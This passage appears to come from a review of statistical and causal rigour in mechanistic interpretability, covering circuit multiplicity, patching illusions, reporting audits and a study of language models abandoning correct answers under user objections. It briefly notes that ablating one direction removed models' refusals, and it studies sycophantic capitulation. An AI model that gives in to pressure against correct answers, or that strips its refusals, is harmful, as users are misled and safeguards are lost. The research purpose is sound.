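| $A$ and $B$ | Correct | 1 (correct) | 1 (correct) |

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each subnetwork, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret the units as logic gates that matched the activations, for a total of 45,543.

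Méloux and colleagues also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They tested the units by swapping activations between inputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether. So even interventions that test a specific algorithm didn't single one out, though the researchers tried only two.

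As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations (interpreted circuits) rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

The totals depend on how circuits are counted. Two circuits that differ by one unit count as two explanations, although many researchers would regard them as variants of one. The search also skipped the largest circuits, so the true total is higher. Méloux and colleagues emphasise that these are toy networks. Language models perform many tasks at once, which may leave them less spare capacity for alternative circuits. This has not been shown, however, and a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

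How much this matters depends on the claim. If a researcher only wants to predict or control the output, any of the perfect circuits may be enough. If the claim is that the network computes XOR in a particular way, the rival circuits are evidence against it until some intervention rules them out. If no available intervention can rule them out, an accurate report includes all the candidates.

### A pathway the model doesn't use

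An intervention can also create the pathway it appears to discover. This can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a layer and leave the rest of the activations alone. If $b$ is the activation on the current prompt, $s$ the activation on the other prompt and $v$ a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

$$b + \big((s-b)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 higher on the other prompt but doesn't affect any later part of the network. The second feeds directly into the output but is the same on both prompts. Patching both activations doesn't change the output. But patching only along the diagonal, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt2$, adds ½ to each activation, because the difference between the prompts has a component of $1/\sqrt2$ in this direction.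 The output then rises by ½. The patch has copied information from the first activation into the second, which the network itself never does.

Researchers are likely to find such directions if they look for whatever changes the output most. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does roughly this, using gradient descent to learn a direction that produces the desired answer when patched. Makelov and colleagues used it on the name task in GPT-2 small and found a direction in a feed-forward layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier analysis had found that layer's role negligible. Such directions can easily arise in feed-forward layers. In GPT-2 small, each of these layers has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no influence on the output.

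To detect the problem, they split the learned direction into a part that doesn't change the output of later weights and a part that does, then patched only the second part. If the effect mostly disappears, it depended on information that the network doesn't normally use.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that this test also rejects good explanations. Its example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input $x$ into three activations $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second plus the third. Both sides agree that the third activation carries the signal. If the input is 1 and a researcher replaces the third activation with its value from a run with input 5, the output becomes 5. Patching only the part of this activation's direction that affects the output gives 1.8, so the test would classify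 the direction as an illusion.

This result depends on leaving that part shorter than length 1. If the researcher rescales it to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the faithful direction passes, although the reply says that rescaling makes the problem worse. But the misleading direction, the diagonal of the first two activations, then passes too. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, closer to 5 than the faithful direction gets. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this toy network, with or without rescaling.

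Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the learned directions in feed-forward layers produced the predicted answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had measured the change in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer. The remaining disagreement is about the method's purpose. Wu and colleagues consider these directions facts about the network's geometry that are worth discovering. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, a direction that changes the output is a control handle, and showing that the model uses it in its own computation requires further evidence.

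Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a simpler control, which is to patch the whole state at the same place. This patch requires no training, so its effect comes from the network alone. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if the other directions move the output the opposite way.

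For example, suppose the output responds equally to two activations, and the prompts again differ by 1 in the first activation. Patching the whole state changes the output by 1. Patching only the most effective direction changes it by 1.207, and patching only the perpendicular direction by −0.207. A method that selects for larger effects will return the most effective direction, even though the excess of 0.207 comes from moving the second activation, which is the same on both prompts.

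In experiments on 14 models, DAS with its usual training objective produced a larger effect than the whole state on almost all tasks when applied just before the output. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction learned from film reviews moved the answer about three times as far as the whole state did. In Llama-3.2-3B, a learned direction exceeded the whole-state effect on all 100 test pairs in one task, so testing more pairs would not have exposed the excess. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the whole-state effect instead of maximizing its own.

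A direction can be misleading even when patching it has no larger an effect than patching the whole state. In the last example, patching along the diagonal adds ½ to each activation and changes the output by 1, the same as patching the whole state, but half of that change comes from the second activation, which doesn't differ between the two prompts. To rule this out, a researcher has to check that the activations responsible for the effect differ between the prompts before any patching.

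## Where are the checks left out, and what does a study that includes them look like?

Researchers who audited interpretability papers found that few state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Nobody seems to have published a similar audit of sample sizes or number formats, so there is no reliable figure for how often papers leave out those checks. Some studies include most of these checks. One study of why language models abandon correct answers is unusually thorough, but its intervals don't support one of its main conclusions.

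### An audit of stated assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a causal claim. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) lists three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and the output measure captures the behaviour in question. If any of these is false, the study has a design error.

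Lin and Liu coded papers on four points:

- whether the abstract makes a causal claim and names a basis for it
- whether the main text states identification assumptions
- whether the authors test an assumption in a way that could prove it wrong
- whether they present a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, as causal evidence without separately stating the assumptions it depends on

One coder applied this scheme to ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on the name task. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested an assumption, but three included a partial sensitivity analysis. Five presented a validation score as causal evidence without stating the assumptions, and three did so with caveats. The other two, both critiques of existing methods, kept the score and the assumptions separate.

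Two coders then independently labelled 30 papers, and neither found a dedicated section in any of them. But they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and abstracts rarely mention how the main text is organised, so they were almost certain to find none. Their result therefore adds little to the audit of ten papers, for which the coder searched the main texts. The two coders also agreed on the label for stated assumptions in only 57% of cases. The number of papers that relied on a validation score was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu settled the disagreements.

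The audit covers papers chosen to represent different methods, so its counts can't show how common these omissions are. Even if the sample were random, finding no assumptions section in ten papers would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one. Authors can also state assumptions without giving them a heading. The audit is good evidence that the field has no convention for stating assumptions, but weaker evidence that researchers ignore them.

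Lin and Liu's argument, which doesn't depend on the counts, is that interpretability researchers who claim a causal effect should state the conditions under which their data can establish it, as economists usually have to. Researchers would say in the abstract whether their claim is causal and how the evidence supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, give a test or a possible counterexample for each, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed.

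They suggest that Wang and colleagues could have listed the absence of parallel pathways as an assumption, which would have shown readers what to test before Makelov and colleagues raised the problem. The example fits only loosely, because Makelov and colleagues studied directions found by optimisation, while Wang and colleagues patched whole attention heads. It still illustrates how stating an assumption can help other researchers choose what to test.

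Lin and Liu would exempt authors who avoid causal language, which is their reply to the objection that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the methods of causal inference. They accept the risk that the new sections would become boilerplate, and want reviewers to receive guidance on telling substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones.

In a second audit of reporting practice, a pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, 53.5% of claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, with a 95% interval of about 44 to 63%. Language models labelled the claims, with limited human checking. One common pattern was generalising from a single distribution. This is the closest either audit comes to measuring missing replication, but Joshi and colleagues report no separate count for it. They also ask readers not to cite their results as evidence that the underlying findings are untrustworthy.

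### An unreported choice of token

A smaller audit concerns sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, is meant to represent one concept. To find out whether a latent matters, researchers remove it and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. A latent can be active at hundreds of tokens, and researchers usually measure the change at the token where it is most active.

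Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, examined five papers on removing single latents. In the sections Noël reviewed, four of the papers didn't state where the effect was measured, and the fifth used one hand-picked token. Noël recorded only what the papers report, so some authors may have controlled the position without mentioning it.

The position matters because similar latents in two dictionaries for the same model are often most active at different tokens. Noël matched similar latents in six dictionaries that Google had released for Gemma-2-2B. Between any two dictionaries, only 30 to 48% of the matched latents were most active at the same token. A researcher who compares the effects of matched latents in the usual way is therefore mostly comparing measurements at different tokens.

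Noël measured this distortion by training six dictionaries from the same starting point, so that each latent had a counterpart in the other five. In Gemma-2-2B, 7.6% of the variance in measured effects appeared to come from particular latents having different effects in different dictionaries. When Noël measured all six dictionaries at the same tokens, the estimate fell to zero. In Gemma-3-1B it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under another rule for choosing the shared tokens.

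More data increased the disagreement about tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, two dictionaries gave the same token for 18.1% of latents when Noël used 96 text sequences, but for only 10.0% with 1,536, because a larger corpus contains more candidates. Studies can solve this problem by reporting the position or using the same one for all dictionaries.

Another of Noël's comparisons shows why a study should report its output measure, since the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. Noël compared the rarest latents of a trained dictionary with latents of a random dictionary that were active equally often. The trained latents had 0.68 times the effect of the random ones (interval 0.46 to 0.96). When each effect was divided by the size of the change made to the activations, the ratio became 1.69 (interval 1.17 to 2.50). Both results are statistically significant, but in opposite directions. These findings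 come from one author and two models of the same family.

### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe how peer review failed to catch a contradiction between two seemingly credible papers. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed competing explanations of how a neural network carries out group operations, which are rules for combining two elements, like adding hours on a clock. In 2025, a third paper brought the two explanations under one framework. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that each was partly right, but that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare.

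A larger sample probably wouldn't have settled the dispute. A network that combines two elements of a finite group has few enough possible inputs that a researcher can test them all, which removes sampling error. To settle it, the two teams would have had to apply the same tests to the same network, or at least describe their interventions and measures in enough detail for someone else to do so.

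Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and partial results that are too small for a paper. They want the community to turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and to track which claims depend on which evidence. Biologists have had a comparable standard for microarray experiments since 2001, listing the minimum information to report. The interpretability platform doesn't exist yet and would depend on volunteers. Lan and colleagues also warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

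### Seven studies side by side

The table compares seven causal studies. Wang and colleagues' paper is included for historical context, and the other six are from 2025 and 2026. The studies are not a representative sample, because most were chosen for having at least one of the checks.

| Study | Inputs | Distributions | Models | How the main result is stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 (history) | 100,000 sentences for the model's baseline | 15 templates for one task | GPT-2 small | Average logit difference, and share of sentences with the right name preferred |
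| Braun and colleagues, 2025 | 200 to 500 examples per steering vector | 36 datasets | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Average effect, and share of prompts moved the wrong way |
| Huang, 2026 | 100 held-out examples, more in a second run | Word copying and addition | GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2 | Average effect with a 95% bootstrap interval |
| Kousar and Zia, 2026 | 50,000 images | One image set | MambaVision, DeiT-Small and Swin-T | Difference from a size-matched control, with a 90% interval |
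| Rai and colleagues, 2026 | 600 search prompts and 200 test prompts per variant | 32 variants of four tasks | Three language models | Share of circuits that transfer, judged against a bootstrap noise floor |
| Asiaee, 2026 | Up to 2,000 prompts | One language task | GPT-2 small | Average recovery with a 95% confidence sequence |
| Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026 | 97 to 177 questions per model | One dataset, with four kinds of objection in five wordings each | Three ablated, out of eight tested | Change in rate with a 95% bootstrap interval |

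Studies that are thorough on one check tend to be weak on another. Braun and colleagues tested 36 datasets but only one model, and Kousar and Zia used 50,000 images, all from one image set. Kousar and Zia ran their experiments in fp32, as did Aamir and Bin Adil.

*Explanation Multiplicity*, the study of one task in GPT-2 small, pre-registered a plan covering 18,480 combinations of search method, ablation method, output measure and other settings. One of the planned rules for choosing a circuit's size returned no circuit for 52.3% of the combinations it applied to. The study reports this failure rate, which would be missing from a paper that presented only one successful combination. Its intervals describe the uncertainty within this grid of settings and don't extend to other tasks or models.

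### When it is reasonable to leave a check out

Exploratory work doesn't need a narrow interval for every observation. A wrong hypothesis formed from reading ten outputs does little harm if someone tests it before relying on it. Lan and colleagues think the field benefited from a flexible start but now has enough experience to begin setting standards.

This defence does not hold once a paper presents the observation as an established result. It is also weak for automated searches. Asiaee points out that these searches often scan many candidates and refine the hypothesis along the way, so an estimate from a fixed sample can mislead. During the work on dictionaries, Noël withdrew five claims and rejected two further mechanisms because results that held on 96 text sequences failed on 384. Each of those results had been statistically significant and had replicated on subsets of the data.

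Very large effects are a better reason to skip a formal interval. Suppose removing a head lowers the logit difference by 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between sentences. With ten independent sentences, the 95% interval runs from about 2.3 to 3.7, so ten are enough to show that the head matters on sentences like these. According to Aamir and Bin Adil, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found an effect of this kind when they removed a single direction from several models and the models largely stopped refusing requests.

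Conferences now use checklists to ask authors whether they report suitable error bars. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), a paper on an agent that uses tools to interpret models, answers that all its error bars are much smaller than the effects. That answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it doesn't specify whether the bars cover variation between prompts, random seeds or something else. An effect that is large on one dataset may be small on another, and rounding can produce an apparently large effect, as it did in Zhu's four-way difference between merged models.

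Memory and compute requirements are a good reason to limit some checks. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes in bf16 and 280 in fp32. Exact interventions can be even more demanding. For example, patching every edge of GPT-2 small on 100 prompts takes more than three million runs. Researchers who lack the resources for the full check can still run it on a subset of inputs or edges.

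Better reporting takes little extra work. Stating the number format takes one sentence, and a bootstrap interval for an average needs no further model runs if the researcher has saved the effect on each input. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study of whether interventions can correct language models' errors on medical messages, uses standard confidence intervals for its rates and a paired test to compare interventions. A paper can also list the checks it left out. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, names two checks on random seeds that it did not run, so readers know not to assume that the results are stable across seeds.

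### Testing whether a model gives in

Aamir and Bin Adil included most of these checks in their study of capitulation. They wanted to know whether a single direction in the residual stream controls flips, in which a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one after the user objects.

They published their six hypotheses, pass marks, list of models and order of experiments before collecting any data. They also required the new software to reproduce an earlier result: the flip rate had to fall within the previously published interval of 36.2% to 47.3%, and it was 42.2%. Later they listed their deviations from the plan, such as dropping four exploratory measurements.

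The 568 questions came from the TriviaQA dataset. The objections were of four kinds: a simple expression of doubt, an appeal to an expert, an expression of distress, and an appeal to what other people think. Each kind had five wordings. A fixed rule assigned every question one wording of each kind, so all eight models received the same objections to the same question. The models came from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

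Aamir and Bin Adil calculated a direction using only questions on which a model had flipped after some objections and held firm after others. For each question, they subtracted the average activations of the firm answers from those of the flips, then averaged these differences across questions. This stops the direction from merely separating hard questions from easy ones. To test how well it distinguished flips from firm answers, they left out one question at a time, recalculated the direction from the rest, and applied it to the omitted question.

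The direction had to reach an AUC of 0.70 and beat a null control in which the flip and firm labels were shuffled within each question. The smaller models' directions all fell short of 0.70, while those of the 7-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models reached 0.778, 0.710 and 0.720. Most of the smaller models' directions did beat the null control, so those models' activations contained some information about flipping.

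As a positive control, Aamir and Bin Adil applied the same procedure to a direction that was certain to exist, separating conversations with an objection from those without. The control scored a perfect 1.000 in every model. This rules out a completely broken procedure, but the control is too easy to show that the procedure would reliably find a weak direction. Planting a signal of known, modest strength in the activations would test sensitivity better.

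The measurements are also too imprecise for a pass mark as exact as 0.70. Llama-8B's score of 0.710 came from 84 questions with four answers each. By a standard approximation, the standard error of such a score is at least about 0.03 if the answers are independent, so a repeat could easily fall below the pass mark. The reported score is also the best of about 30 layers, which tends to inflate it, and leaving out one question at a time doesn't correct for this.

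### A result that disappeared with new wordings

In an earlier study, Aamir and Bin Adil used one fixed sentence for each kind of objection and found that Llama-3.2-1B was much more likely to give in to an emotional objection than to a simple one. The number of questions on which only the emotional objection caused a flip was 4.0 times the number on which only the simple one did, the largest effect in that study. With five wordings of each kind, the ratio fell to 0.86 (30 questions against 35).

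The original claim did not hold up, and they conclude that the earlier result was specific to those sentences. That is plausible, but the new study also added questions, and the winner's curse could explain part of the decline because this had been the largest effect. They could separate these explanations by analysing only the questions that received the original wording.

The result was clearer in the larger models. Simple doubt was more effective against Qwen-7B (a ratio of 15 to 49), and emotional pressure was more effective against Llama-8B (45 to 19). Both results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the pattern held when the wording varied.

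One of their predictions failed. They had expected objections to turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, whatever the size of the model. In the smallest Qwen model, a right answer was five times as likely to turn wrong as a wrong answer was to turn right, but by 7 billion parameters the two rates were about equal. Because they had registered the prediction, they couldn't claim afterwards that they had expected this result.

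### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

Finally, Aamir and Bin Adil removed the direction at every layer of three models and measured the flip rate again. They used held-out questions that the model had at first answered correctly with and without the intervention, and they resampled whole questions in the bootstrap. The standard errors in the last column are calculated here by dividing the width of each interval by 3.92.

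| Model | AUC of the direction | Questions | Flip rate before | Change in points | 95% interval | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 (failed) | 97 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.778 (passed) | 150 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 (passed narrowly) | 177 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to 4.8 | 1.7 |

They conclude that a direction's AUC predicts whether removing it changes behaviour. The direction with the highest score had a significant effect, and the other two didn't. But as with a failed replication, one significant and one non-significant result don't establish that two effects differ, so a researcher has to compare them directly:

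$$z = \frac{d_1-d_2}{\sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2+\text{SE}_2^2}},$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two changes and ±1.96 is again the threshold for significance.

The difference in effect between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B is −6.2 points with a standard error of 2.5, so $z$ is about −2.5 and the effects very probably differ. The difference between Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B is −2.7 points with a standard error of 2.7, so $z$ is about −1.0. The 95% interval runs from −8.0 to 2.6 points, so the data are compatible with a much larger effect in Qwen-7B or a somewhat larger one in Qwen-1.5B.

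Suppose the true effect in both Qwen models was a reduction of 3.6 points, the precision-weighted average of the two results. With these standard errors, exactly one result would be significant about half the time. The pattern Aamir and Bin Adil found is therefore what one could expect if the score made no difference.

The formula treats the two estimates as independent, although both models answered questions from the same pool. If the same questions tended to raise or lower both estimates, the standard error of the difference would be smaller. The difference between the two Qwen models would be significant only if their estimates had a correlation of about 0.75 or more, which is unlikely because the models answered only some of the same questions.

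Aamir and Bin Adil write that removing Qwen-1.5B's direction "moves nothing". But the interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, which is the whole effect in Qwen-7B, so the two effects could be equal. The interval for Llama-8B excludes a reduction of that size, so its result is much better evidence of a smaller effect or none.

That leaves the contrast between Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, which does not isolate the role of the score because the models differ in family, training data and size as well as in AUC. The intervention software also made Llama-8B fall into repetitive loops on 13% of its answers, compared with under 1% in the software used for the other experiments. The loops were equally common with and without the intervention, so they don't bias the comparison within Llama, but they could make the intervention's effect on Llama differ from its effect on Qwen.

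The contrast also depends on how one counts answers in which the model withdrew its claim without giving another. If these are excluded, the change in Llama-8B becomes +0.4 points, with an interval of −3.8 to 4.7. Qwen-7B rarely withdrew an answer, so its result would probably stay about the same, in which case $z$ falls to about −1.8.

The three effects also don't follow the order of the scores. The direction with the lowest score reduced flips by 2.1 points, while the direction with the middle score was followed by a slight increase. Three models are too few for any ordering to be strong evidence, but this one doesn't favour the claim. The effect in Qwen-7B is significant on its own and remains the best-supported finding.

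Even if removing the direction lowered the flip rate by 4.8 points in Qwen-7B and did nothing in Qwen-1.5B, as claimed, this study would probably have missed the difference between the models, because a comparison of this size would have a power of about 42%. If the true difference were the observed 2.7 points, reaching 80% power would take about eight times as many questions for each model.

Aamir and Bin Adil had planned to repeat the ablation in the 14-billion-parameter model, but they reached their spending limit. Running everything in fp32 had made the experiments more expensive. They expect removal to have no effect in that model. A non-significant result would only weakly support this expectation, because with a standard error similar to the others it would also be compatible with a reduction of several points.

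A stronger test would remove several directions with different scores from the same model, one at a time, and use the same questions for each. The comparison would then be paired, and differences between model families would not affect it. The test should also include random directions. The negative control in this study was a different model, so it can't show how much removing an arbitrary direction would have changed Qwen-7B's flip rate.

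A larger sample would not fix one design problem. Each question received only one objection of each kind, so a flip and a firm answer to the same question always followed different kinds of objection. The direction may therefore partly represent the kind of objection rather than the model's tendency to give in. Aamir and Bin Adil checked this by calculating a separate direction for each kind. In Qwen-7B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. All were positive, which suggests some shared signal, but the lowest means that two of the directions were nearly perpendicular. Using two wordings of the same kind of objection on each question would let the researchers compare flips and firm answers while keeping the kind of objection constant.
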